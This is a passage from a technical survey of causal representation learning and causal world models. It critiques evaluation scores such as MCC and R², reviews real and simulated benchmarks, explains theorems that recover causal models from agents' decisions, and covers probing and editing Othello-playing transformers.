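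DCI disentanglement gives this encoder a much lower score. A second model, called a probe, predicts each true variable from the learned ones, and the score depends on how the importance of each learned variable is spread. Here the probe finds t = 2.78a − 2.22b and m = 2.78b − 2.22a. If we use the sizes of the coefficients as importances, 56% of the importance of a goes to t and 44% to m. The score for one learned variable is

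D = 1 − (entropy of its shares)/(ln d),

where d is the number of true variables. This gives 0.37 for a and for b, and 1 for the heater. Weighting them by their total importance (5, 5 and 1) gives 0.43 overall.

A third common score, R², is the share of the variance in the true variables that a probe can explain. It is 1 here because the encoder has lost no information. So the same encoder gets 0.99, 0.43 or 1, depending on the score. None of these scores uses the arrows, so a model that recovered the variables perfectly but reversed every arrow in the chain would get 1 on both MCC and R².

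### When the scores mislead

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, February 2026) tested these scores on artificial encoders. The researchers built each encoder from a formula, so they knew exactly what it had recovered and could attribute any misleading result to the score itself.

Correlated variables were the most serious problem for MCC. It rose as high as 0.97 for encoders that mixed the variables. For a two-variable mixture like ours with mixing weight ε, the correlation between a learned variable and its partner is

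(1 + ερ)/√(1 + ε² + 2ερ),

where ρ is the correlation between the true variables. This approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1, whatever the mixing. With ε = 0.8 and ρ = 0, our encoder's MCC would be 0.85 instead of 0.99. The disentanglement score erred in the other direction, falling close to zero for almost any mixing, so it could hardly distinguish an encoder that mixed the variables from one that had learned nothing.

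Causal representation learning is hard to score because variables that cause one another are usually correlated. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² in this case, but R² can't detect mixing between variables. When researchers control the system, they can do better by training on correlated variables and computing the score on test data in which each variable was set independently, as the CITRIS paper does.

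Other settings caused different errors:

- **Missing variables.** MCC was 1 even when the encoder kept only one of ten independent variables, because it scored only the matched pairs. R² correctly fell to about 0.1. With unlimited data, the disentanglement score also approaches 1 in this case.
- **Redundant variables.** If one variable is a function of another, an encoder can drop it without losing information, and R² correctly stays high. But when the dropped variable depended on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, the probe missed the relationship and R² fell.
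- **Too many learned numbers.** When an encoder spread each variable over several numbers, MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as their count grew, although the variables were still fully recoverable. For an encoder that mixed the variables, the disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the learned numbers went from 1.5 to 10 times as many as the true variables.
- **Few samples.** MCC reached 0.83 for pure noise when there were half as many learned numbers as samples. It picks the best match among many chance correlations. R² stayed near zero because the researchers computed it on held-out data.

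Joshi and colleagues warn against using MCC when the number of learned numbers exceeds a tenth of the number of samples, but their own formula doesn't quite support a fixed ratio. The formula gives a chance score of roughly √(2 ln m / n) for m learned numbers and n samples. That is 0.48 for 10 numbers and 20 samples, well below the 0.83 they observed, but only 0.08 for 1,000 numbers and 2,000 samples, although the ratio is the same. Their safer recommendation is to score a random encoder of the same size on the same number of samples and report its score alongside the learned encoder's.

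These experiments show that the scores can mislead, but not how often they have done so for trained encoders. MCC, the most vulnerable score, was also the most common in the 62 papers that Joshi and colleagues reviewed: 25 used MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used DCI.

### A test on real light

Most methods for learning causal variables have been tested only on synthetic data that their inventors generated to fit the methods' assumptions. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two computer-controlled devices built to provide real data with known causes. One is a wind tunnel, and the other is a light tunnel with a coloured light source at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarisers in between. Sensors measure the light at several points, and the tunnel can collect millions of measurements or tens of thousands of images a day unattended.

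The researchers drew a causal graph of each device from physics and checked it with randomised experiments. An arrow means that setting the first variable changes later measurements of the second. A missing arrow may only mean that the effect was too weak to detect, so a learned arrow that counts as a mistake in the structural Hamming distance (SHD) may be real.

Gamella and colleagues tested algorithms on variables that the devices measured directly. Two algorithms found the strong, linear effects of the light source on the sensors, but they had trouble detecting the nonlinear effects of the polarisers and the effects of some weak extra lights. On time series from the wind tunnel, an algorithm designed for such data did about as well as random guessing.

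In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge then used the light tunnel for the harder problem, in which an algorithm also has to find the variables. The hidden variables were the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarisers. The algorithms saw only camera images and, in one case, sensor readings.

The tunnel meets the central assumption of the identifiability theorems, that different values of the causes produce different images. Each polariser's angle can be worked out from a halo at the edge of the image, which is formed by reflections from the polarisers' frames. The halo is needed because the amount of light that gets through depends only on the angle between the polarisers. An ordinary network trained on the variables' true values recovered all five variables from new images.

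The researchers chose the values of the five variables with a computer program so that the hidden causal graph could satisfy each method's assumptions. The arrows between the hidden variables therefore existed only in that program. The experiment tests whether a method works on real images of its variables, but not whether the method's assumptions about causal graphs hold in nature.

They ran one method from each of three families, and repeated every test on images and readings from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel:

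| Method | Data it needs | Real tunnel | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | An intervention on each variable | MCC 0.285, SHD 7.6 | MCC 0.891, SHD 2.0 |
| Multiview | Several kinds of measurement with shared causes | Found the colours, failed to separate the angles | About the same |
| CITRIS | A time series with known intervention targets | R² of 0.09 for matching variables | R² of 0.12 |

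The contrastive method did fairly well on simulated images and badly on real ones, so something about the real images must have caused its failure. Gamella, Bing and Runge suspect noise from the flickering light source and the camera's sensor, because the method assumes that the same causes always produce exactly the same image. On the real data, the method also returned very different graphs depending on its random starting point. With only ten pairs among five variables, an SHD of 7.6 means it got most of the graph wrong.

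The other two methods also failed on the simulator, so real-world noise can't be the whole explanation. The training may have got stuck, or the networks or the amount of data may have been unsuitable. In the multiview test, one set of measurements gave an almost perfect reading of a polariser's angle, yet the image encoder still failed to learn the angle.

The five variables were correlated in the contrastive test, which can inflate MCC. A score as low as 0.285 is therefore convincing evidence of failure, but there is some doubt about how well the method separated the variables in the simulator. The CITRIS scores don't have this problem because the researchers computed them on independently sampled variables.

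The tunnel is much simpler than most environments, so a failure there is a bad sign for a method that is supposed to work on robots and roads, while a success is less informative.

### More complicated scenes

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses artificial images of complicated scenes. Its 24 simulated scenes include colliding objects, robots in kitchens and city traffic, and have between 3 and 129 causal variables. Because the researchers control the simulator, they can test a method on data that fit or violate its assumptions.

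On three scenes that did not fit the assumptions, a network trained with the correct answers had an average MCC of 0.99. The best method without those answers reached 0.58. R² was much higher:

| Method | Average MCC | Average R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the correct answers | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
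| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The high R² and low MCC suggest that the encoders kept most of the information but mixed the variables. Reporting only R² could make Contrastive Learning look almost perfect. However, the theory behind Contrastive Learning and Multiview guarantees only that they recover groups of variables, not that they separate the variables within a group.

Videos were harder. On two scenes, five methods designed for time series had an MCC of at most 0.25 and an R² between 0.49 and 0.65. This result is particularly relevant to world models because they learn from sequences.

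Satisfying the assumptions helped. Sufficient Change needs images from many different conditions, and its MCC clearly improved when Chen and colleagues generated a version of one scene with enough of them. Mislabeling the conditions hurt its performance more than having too few. The theorems' assumptions therefore seem to matter in practice, but someone collecting data in a real factory may not be able to satisfy them. CausalVerse also has no sensor noise, and such noise may be why the contrastive method failed in the light tunnel.

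### Task success as a substitute

When the true graph is unknown, researchers often measure whether a causal model helps an agent complete tasks, although task success also depends on how the agent uses the model. Song and Cai's May 2027 conference paper, *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, provides a useful comparison because some of its agents received the true graph.

The agents were language models that used separate tools, such as a shop's payment and delivery systems. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks described in text, and the retail and airline tasks involve serving customers. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

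| World model | ALFWorld | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Past sequences, no causal graph | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Graph based on correlations | 35.1 | 43.9 | 21.9 |
| True causal graph | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| CausalCompose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

The true graph did better than the correlation-based graph in all three settings, which is mild evidence that correct arrows help. But on the airline tasks, the true graph did worse than using past sequences with no graph. CausalCompose, Song and Cai's own system, did better than the true graph in every setting, although it had to discover its graph from the agents' interactions.

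CausalCompose's advantage must come from something other than graph accuracy, because a discovered graph can't be more accurate than the true one. CausalCompose also checks whether an action's prerequisites are met, predicts its effects, and has the agent revise the action if there is a problem. Presentation also matters. When Song and Cai highlighted the current goal in the agent's instructions without changing the graphs, success on customer-service tasks rose from 45% to 75% with the true graph and from 45% to 60% with a discovered one.

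Some of the differences in the table are also small. ALFWorld has 134 tasks, so the agent with the true graph completed 57 and the agent with no world model completed 56. Song and Cai give no confidence intervals for these results and describe them as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings.

Interventional error showed a much clearer difference between the models in the synthetic system. As a hidden confounder was strengthened, the sequence model's squared error under intervention rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of the model with the true graph stayed at about 0.04. Task success might not have revealed this difference if the agent had used the predictions badly.

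### Auditing a claim: the CausalVAE plug-in

*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, April 2026) reports that adding a causal module to a world model raised its score on counterfactual questions from 11.0 to 41.0. The module sits between the encoder and the transition function. It learns a matrix of arrows between parts of the state, with a penalty for loops, and passes a revised state to the transition function. The paper presents the higher score as evidence that counterfactual predictions became more reliable, and the learned matrix as a meaningful account of the physics.

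The evaluators test the model on a simulation of three bodies that attract one another through gravity. They shift one variable, by default the horizontal position of the first body, and run the simulation for one step. The model then ranks a set of possible next observations, and its score is the percentage of cases in which it ranks the correct one first.

So the intervention changed the simulator's state, and nobody set a variable in the learned graph to check what changed. If the model receives an image of the shifted body, the task is ordinary prediction from an unusual starting position, which a model could do without any arrows between its state variables.

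The increase is also less dramatic than it looks. The paper reports the average of one divided by the correct observation's rank, which rose from 0.535 to 0.689. Together with the first score, these averages imply that the original model ranked the correct observation first or second in at least 88% of cases, and the new model in at least 90%. Choosing at random between the new model's top two would have put the correct one first about 45% of the time, slightly more often than the model itself did. The module therefore reduced a strong tendency to prefer one wrong answer, but didn't eliminate it.

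The result was one of the two largest among 32 comparisons of models with and without the module. The score rose in 21 of them, stayed the same in one and fell in ten, in one case from 52.6 to 35.9. The results table marks the declines with a dash instead of giving their size.

Ding and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using a different version of the world model. Its score rose from 11.5 to 31.0 with the full method and was still 27.7 without the causal module. About five-sixths of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the module, and presumably came from changes to the training. The module did help with ordinary predictions, where removing it lowered the share of correct first choices from 91% to 80%. We can't be sure that the increase from 11.0 to 41.0 has the same explanation, because the researchers don't report this breakdown for that model.

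The evidence about the graph is weaker still. Ding and colleagues compared the learned matrix with one calculated from the simulator's equations, which shows how much each variable affects the others over one step. They looked for similar overall patterns and did not calculate an SHD or an SID. An exact match was impossible because each of the three bodies pulls on the other two, which makes six influences, and a graph without loops can include at most three of them. The learned matrix also connects variables within one time step, while the simulator's matrix connects one step to the next.

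The paper includes a theorem that the method identifies the true graph. The theorem assumes that training with the simulator's true states has already fixed the variables. But fixing the variables doesn't fix the arrows, as the heater chain and its reversal show. The proof also includes no argument for its claim that the training objective has only one best graph.

The evidence supports the modest claim that, in this simulation, a world model trained in stages, with access to the true states and with the added module, more often picked the correct next observation after a body was moved by setting its state variables. It doesn't support the claim that the learned arrows are causal, or that they produced the improvement. A direct test would replace the learned matrix with a wrong one of the same size, retrain the rest of the system in the same way, and see whether the score falls.

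## What an agent's competence shows about its causal knowledge

Success at a fixed set of tasks is weak evidence that an agent has the right causal graph, because it can succeed for many other reasons. Continued success after the environment changes is stronger evidence. If the heater breaks or the meter sticks, an agent whose graph has the arrows reversed should sooner or later make a bad decision. This is the idea behind Richens and Everitt's theorem that robust agents must have learned a causal model. "Learned" here means that somebody could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions.

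Richens and Everitt point out that the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often credit with a similar result, shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state. A controller that always does the same thing meets this condition and needs no knowledge of the system.

### Decisions, utilities and shifts

Richens and Everitt describe a task with a causal influence diagram, a causal graph with two special nodes, a decision D and a utility U. Arrows into D show what the agent observes before deciding, and arrows into U show what the utility depends on. The environment's mechanisms are given, and the agent chooses its policy, which is the rule that sets D. An agent's regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

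In one version of the heater system, the heater is on or off and the room is warm or cold. A visitor has to decide whether to wear a coat into the room without knowing its temperature. The utility is 1 for wearing the coat in a cold room or leaving it off in a warm one, and 0 otherwise.

The changes to the environment are local interventions, which replace a variable's value by a rule that depends on no other variable, such as "set it to on", "add two degrees" or "swap on and off". This restriction avoids assuming the graph in advance. An intervention that made the temperature depend on the meter, for example, would create a loop if the temperature already affected the meter. A mixture applies one local intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

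The tasks must satisfy two assumptions. The first is that the decision doesn't affect any environment variable that matters to the utility, which is true of the decision about the coat. The second is that no single decision is best in every possible environment, because we can't learn anything about the heating from someone who always wants a coat.

Under these assumptions, Richens and Everitt prove three theorems:

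1. If an agent makes the best decision under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all variables upstream of the utility.
2. If its regret is at most δ, its policies determine an approximate model. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The recovered graph may lack some weak arrows but contains no false ones.
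3. Conversely, a causal model is enough to work out the best decision after any soft intervention, for any utility that depends on the same variables. Small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret.

The first two theorems hold for almost all environments. One exception is an environment where a variable changes only the spread of the utility, not its average, because such a variable never affects which decision is best.

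These results limit what training can achieve. Passive records of the Gaussian heater chain do not determine its arrows, so no training method can guarantee from those records alone that an agent will cope with every local intervention on the chain. The missing causal information has to come from an extra assumption or from data from the changed environments.

### Reading a probability off a decision

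The proof of the first theorem shows how to recover the model. Suppose that switching the heater on makes the room warm with probability 0.8, and that an analyst who knows the visitor's utility wants to infer this probability from what the visitor wears.

1. Somebody sets the heater to on. The visitor leaves the coat off.
2. The analyst picks a situation in which the other decision is best. If somebody holds the room cold, the visitor should wear the coat.
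3. The analyst mixes the two. With probability q, somebody only sets the heater to on. With probability 1 − q, somebody also holds the room cold. The visitor knows q but not which of the two happened.
4. The analyst varies q. The room is warm with probability 0.8q, so the visitor should wear the coat when 0.8q is below 0.5 and leave it off when 0.8q is above 0.5. The choice flips at q = 0.625.
5. The analyst divides 0.5 by 0.625 and gets 0.8.

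There is exactly one flip because the expected utility of each decision is a straight line in q, and two different lines cross at most once. For other utilities, let Δ₀ be the advantage of the coat when somebody holds the room cold, and Δ₁ its unknown advantage when the heater is on. Then

Δ₁ = Δ₀(1 − 1/q_flip).

Here Δ₀ = 1 and Δ₁ = 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Δ₁ is the 0.2 chance of a cold room minus the 0.8 chance of a warm one. The paper's algorithm estimates the flip point by drawing many values of q at random and counting how often the agent makes each choice.

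The analyst can repeat the procedure with the heater off and with the heater left alone:

| Heater | Choice before mixing | Situation mixed in | Flip point | Inferred chance of a warm room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to on | No coat | Room held cold | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| Set to off | Coat | Room held warm | 0.714 | 0.3 |
| Left alone | No coat | Room held cold | 0.833 | 0.6 |

The first two rows show that setting the heater changes the temperature, so the arrow runs from the heater to the room. If it ran the other way, setting the heater would make no difference, and the choice would flip at 0.833 in every row. We can use the last row to work out how often the heater is on. If that probability is h, then 0.8h + 0.3(1 − h) = 0.6, so h is 0.6. We can therefore infer how the heater behaves from the visitor's decisions about a coat, even if the visitor has never seen it.

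The general proof works backwards in the same way, from the variables that directly affect the utility to their causes, then to the causes of those causes. It holds all the other variables fixed to tell direct causes from indirect ones. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* gives the intuition that an agent able to control its utility despite disturbances must know what affects the utility, what affects those things, and so on.

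If the visitor can't see the wall meter, the meter doesn't affect the utility, so the theorem does not apply to it. If the visitor reads it before deciding, the meter affects the utility through the decision and the theorem covers it. A visitor who copes with every change must then know to ignore the needle when somebody has moved it by hand.

Regret makes the flip point less precise. When the heater is on, a visitor who may accept a decision up to 0.05 worse than the best one could switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656. The analyst would then estimate the chance of a warm room at between 0.76 and 0.84, which is still clearly different from 0.3. But if the heater raised the chance only from 0.50 to 0.52, the possible ranges would overlap, and the analyst would have to leave the arrow out.

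### The experiment on random environments

Richens and Everitt tested the recipe on 1,000 random environments, each with a decision between two options and two hidden on-off variables. One variable caused the other, in a randomly chosen direction. The simulated agent chose the better option unless the worse one stayed within the regret bound, in which case it chose between the two at random.

When the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the algorithm still recovered the correct graph in about 90% of the environments, whereas guessing would have been right half the time. So the algorithm tolerates fairly large mistakes by the agent, at least with two variables. The experiment doesn't show that training produces such agents, because the researchers calculated the decisions directly from the true environment.

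### What the theorems ask of the agent and the analyst

The analyst has to know the visitor's utility function. Suppose the visitor minds being cold without a coat twice as much as being hot in one. The visitor will leave the coat off only if the chance of a warm room exceeds two-thirds, and with the heater on the choice flips at q = 0.833. An analyst who assumed equal costs would infer a 0.6 chance of a warm room instead of the true 0.8.

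In this example, the analyst can check by mixing "hold the room warm" with "hold the room cold" in known proportions, so that the heater no longer matters. The visitor's choice will flip when the chance of a warm room reaches two-thirds, which reveals the relative losses. But this check also relies on interventions, and on knowing that temperature is what the visitor cares about.

The theorem for agents also assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their conclusion stronger, because an agent that copes without this information could also cope with it, by ignoring it. That is correct, but few agents could cope without it. A visitor who observes nothing and knows nothing about q would wear the same clothes whatever q was. A more realistic agent would have to infer the change from what it observes. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with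 Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes one such agent, a planner that starts with a causal model and keeps a joint belief about the current state and which change has happened.

It also matters whether the agent can practise after a change. A visitor who tried both options for a month after every change, and kept the better one, would end up with nearly the same policies as a visitor who understood the heating. An analyst could reconstruct the graph from those policies, although the first visitor knew nothing about the heater beforehand and the information came from the new trials. Richens and Everitt therefore state their conclusion about agents for the case without retraining, where the agent must decide from what it already knows and a description of the change.

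The most demanding assumption is that the agent copes with every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to a narrower range of interventions to still have some causal knowledge, but less. The coat example supports this, because a visitor who copes only with changes to the room's temperature doesn't need to know about the heater, as long as someone always reports the new temperature.

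### When the decision changes the environment

Most robots violate the assumption that the decision doesn't affect the environment. Suppose the visitor now decides whether to run the heater. Running it reduces the visitor's utility by 0.2, and a warm room adds 1. The room is warm with probability 0.8 if the heater runs and 0.3 if it doesn't. If somebody keeps the room cold with probability 1 − q, running the heater is worthwhile when q(0.8 − 0.3) exceeds 0.2, so the better choice changes at q = 0.4.

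This flip point gives the difference of 0.5 but not the two probabilities. A heater that raised the chance from 0.4 to 0.9 would give the same flip point. One flip point determined one probability in the coat example because the room was the same under both options, whereas here each option leads to a different distribution over rooms.

Richens and Everitt expected their first two theorems to extend to tasks in which the agent's actions affect the environment. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that agents which adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model in these tasks too. They also apply the result to sequential tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state.

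In this extension, Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm requires the optimal policy after each shift, while Richens and Everitt's second theorem allows some regret. One robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model only under certain conditions. When they hold, an analyst can use one agent's policies to work out optimal policies for other agents in the same environment. The algorithm can also use causal knowledge the analyst already has.

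### New goals in the same environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that faces new goals in an unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine step by step or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

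An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if δ = 0.2 and the best possible agent achieves a goal 50% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

The theorem states that such an agent's policy determines every transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

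√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.2, this is √(0.5/40), or about 0.11.

The proof again looks for the point where a choice flips. Let P be the chance that a robot's grasp succeeds. The analyst gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press the left button, then make 25 attempts with at most k successes;
- press the right button, then make 25 attempts with more than k successes.

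The robot must first press a button, and its choice shows which outcome it is betting on. As k rises from 0 to 25, a good agent switches from the right button to the left near the median number of successes, which is close to 25P. Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one to return to the starting state and act, and one for the result, so 25 attempts plus the button press give a depth of 51.

The bound often overstates the error. For example, with P = 0.5, the chance of at most 11 successes is 0.345 and the chance of at most 13 is 0.655. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must therefore bet on "more than 11" when k is 11 and on "at most 13" when k is 13. It must switch at 12 or 13, and dividing by 25 gives an estimate of P that is off by 0.02.

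Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at every depth up to 401 has the same error bound of 0.11. Rare transitions are harder to recover. If P = 0.01, with the original depth and failure rate, the error could be 0.022, more than twice the probability, so an agent can meet the requirement without knowing about some rare transitions.

Richens and colleagues trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They then used a simplified algorithm to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals built from up to 50 repetitions, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The estimates improved even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's requirement, which suggests that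 good average performance may be enough in practice. But the researchers had built the agents to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that an analyst can recover such a model from behaviour, not that an agent trained without one would acquire it.

### Why short-sighted agents need no such model

Richens and colleagues also prove that we can learn nothing about the size of any transition probability from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if the agent is optimal. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to reach the desired states in the next step. If one switch lights a lamp 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the agent uses the first, as it would if the figures were 51% and 49%. In the proof, all the actions have identical effects, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

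The coat decision was also a single step, but it revealed exact probabilities because the visitor faced mixtures with a known q, which the analyst could use as a scale to measure the unknown probability. For the grasping robot, the number of successes in 25 attempts serves as the scale. The analyst has neither kind of scale for a short-sighted agent in a fixed environment.

### An arrow that new goals leave open

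Competence at new goals requires less causal knowledge than competence in new environments. Richens and colleagues show this using a state with two variables, X and Y, where X affects Y within the same time step. An agent that has the transition function can plan optimally for every goal, but almost every transition function fits an arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to X equally well.

Suppose X is on half the time after some action, and Y copies X with probability 0.9. The reversed model, in which Y is on half the time and X copies Y with probability 0.9, gives the same transition probabilities. An agent would make the same choices and succeed equally often with either model. But if somebody outside the system held X on, Y would be on 90% of the time, while the reversed model predicts 50%.

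If one of the agent's actions could set X without disturbing Y's mechanism, the transition function for that action would reveal the arrow between X and Y. The theorem about goals therefore shows that the agent's model is correct about the effects of the available actions, while the theorems about changed environments show that it is also correct about the effects of setting the variables. None of these theorems covers counterfactuals, the top level of Pearl's hierarchy.

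### Certifying one transition at a time

Few agents are equally good at everything, and *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a problem for any guarantee that covers all goals. If an agent chooses each action from the current state and the goal alone, and is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some sufficiently deep goal at which it fails more often than that.

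Small mistakes compound over long sequences. Suppose an agent uses a grasp that works 89% of the time when a 90% grasp is available. If a goal requires 100 successful grasps in a row, the agent will achieve it only about a third as often as the best agent. Richens and colleagues note that deeper goals would reveal an arbitrarily accurate model if the failure rate stayed fixed, but such an imperfect agent can't keep its failure rate fixed as the depth grows without limit.

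Lu and colleagues instead certify single transitions. They offer the agent a choice between a goal that requires exactly r successes in n attempts and one that requires exactly r + 1. With no mistakes, an agent that prefers r successes implies that P is at most (r + 1)/(n + 1), and an agent that prefers r + 1 implies that it is at least that large. A failure rate above zero widens these limits. By varying r, the algorithm narrows P to an interval, and it certifies the transition if the true probability lies inside. For certified transitions, the error of the estimate is at most

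1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

This is a large improvement for agents that rarely fail. With 25 attempts, P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.01, the bound is about 0.02, compared with 0.10 from the earlier theorem. With a failure rate of 0.2, the bound is no better than the earlier one (0.115 compared with 0.112).

Issuing a certificate requires knowing the true probability or having a good estimate of it from a simulator or recorded data. The method therefore checks whether an agent's behaviour fits known dynamics and can't be used to discover unknown ones. If a transition is uncertified, the agent may have the wrong model or may plan badly with the right one. Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, it is possible to construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks good.

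In their experiments, errors were smaller for certified transitions than for uncertified ones, partly because the filter keeps only transitions whose true probability fits the agent's choices. A test in a maze with 625 cells was more informative. The agent followed nearly optimal routes to a key and a door that the researchers put at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at uncertified ones. As in the earlier experiment, the agent planned with an explicit learned model. And because a certificate concerns a transition between whole states, it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about arrows within a time step.

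### How far the conclusions reach

The theorems show that an analyst can recover a model from an agent's policy, but not that the agent contains or consults a graph. A visitor could carry a list with the entry "heater on: wear the coat if q is below 0.625" and a similar entry for every other change. An analyst could calculate the 0.8 chance of a warm room from that entry, although no part of the list represents that chance. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan.

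Richens and Everitt would reply that the list is informationally equivalent to a causal model, since any question about interventions that can be answered from the model can also be answered from the list. This is a good reply for someone who wants to extract knowledge from a capable agent, and it explains why the theorems apply to any architecture. It doesn't help much with predicting how an agent will behave outside the range where its competence has been established, because a list and a model that match on every tested change may differ on an untested one.

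Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents and that this favours building explicit world models. The first conclusion follows if "model-free" means lacking the information in a model. The second is less convincing, because if every sufficiently capable agent acquires this information however it learns, the theorem gives no reason to expect one training method to produce such an agent sooner than another. The case for explicit models has to rest on other advantages, such as needing less data or being easier to inspect.

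A more practical objection is that hardly anyone has shown that a real agent meets the premises. The experiments used simulated decision-makers or agents with built-in models, in environments with at most a few hundred states. Outside a simulator, nobody can apply every mixture of interventions to every hidden variable. Regret is also difficult to measure, because the tester must know how well the best possible agent would do after each change, and working that out usually requires the causal model that the test is meant to recover from the agent.

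A tester can sometimes avoid this problem. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and an agent averages 0.99 after some change, its regret there is at most 0.01, whatever the best agent could achieve. The tester can then choose a few changes that bear on a disputed arrow and mix them in known proportions. Two flip points were enough to show that the heater warms the room, but they would not have settled anything about the parts of the graph that those changes left alone.

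## Looking for a causal graph inside a trained network

An analyst with access to a network's internals has an advantage over one who only observes its decisions. The analyst can read all the activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on, change any of them, and rerun the network on the same input. Exact resets, which are hard to arrange for a real robot, are easy here. But these experiments act on the network, not the environment, and the two have different causal graphs.

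The network's graph has an arrow from each activation to the activations that depend on it, while the world's graph has arrows between things such as heaters and rooms. Suppose a network receives the heater setting H and the meter reading M and has learned the best prediction of the room's temperature, H + 0.5M. If an analyst finds the feature (a pattern of activations) that stands for the meter reading and raises it by 1, the predicted temperature rises by 0.5. The network's graph therefore has an arrow from the meter to the temperature, although in the room the temperature affects the meter. This is not an error in the network, because a high reading is evidence of a warm room.

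A network might also represent the world's graph, for instance by calculating the temperature from the heater setting and then the meter reading from the temperature. To show this, researchers have to find the variables inside the network and also show that it uses them in a way that mirrors the environment.

### Reading a variable with a probe

The simplest method is to train a probe to predict some variable from the network's activations. The best-known example uses Othello, a game in which each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, without the board or the rules. The move the transformer ranked most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.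 Memorisation can't explain this, because a network trained without the quarter of all possible games that open on one particular square still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe got at least 20.4% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. A two-layer probe got 1.7% wrong, compared with 25.4% for the untrained network.

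*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe may have worked out the board itself instead of reading it from the network. The same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, which partly answers this objection. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) gave a better answer in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, where they found that a linear probe can read the board if it labels discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The first linear probes had failed because they used the wrong variables. A black disc is "mine" before black's moves and "yours" before white's, so the direction that represents black reverses every turn, and a single linear probe for black can't follow it.

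*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) adds two conditions that rule out trivial successes. A representation is learned only if no equally simple function could read the variable from the network's input, and emergent only if no such function could read it from the output. In the heater network, the meter fails the first condition and the temperature fails the second. In Othello, whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves so far, so only the disc colours meet the first condition.

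A network may learn a variable without using it to produce its output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite experiments in which Elazar and colleagues removed information from a language model's activations. How easily a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much the model's performance depended on it. A successful probe therefore shows only that the activations contain the information.

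### Editing and patching activations

To test whether the output depends on a variable, an analyst can edit the activations, or patch them by copying in activations from a run on another input. Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed one square at a time. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified, say, a square holding a white disc as holding a black one, then let the network finish its calculation. They had to repeat the edit in every later layer, because those layers would otherwise recover the original board from unedited activations. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, so it uses its representation of the board to choose moves, at least on the positions tested.

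A successful edit does not show that the analyst has found the network's exact variable. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) studied transformers trained on a mixture of Othello variants and edited the board by adding a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations. Directions from the classic game worked about as well on one variant as that variant's own directions, although the two sets were only moderately similar. Several directions can therefore be used to change the same behaviour.

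Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use "causal world model" to mean a representation that affects the output. "Causal" here refers to the network's own graph. Their definition covers only the current state of the world, and they leave the effects of actions to future work.

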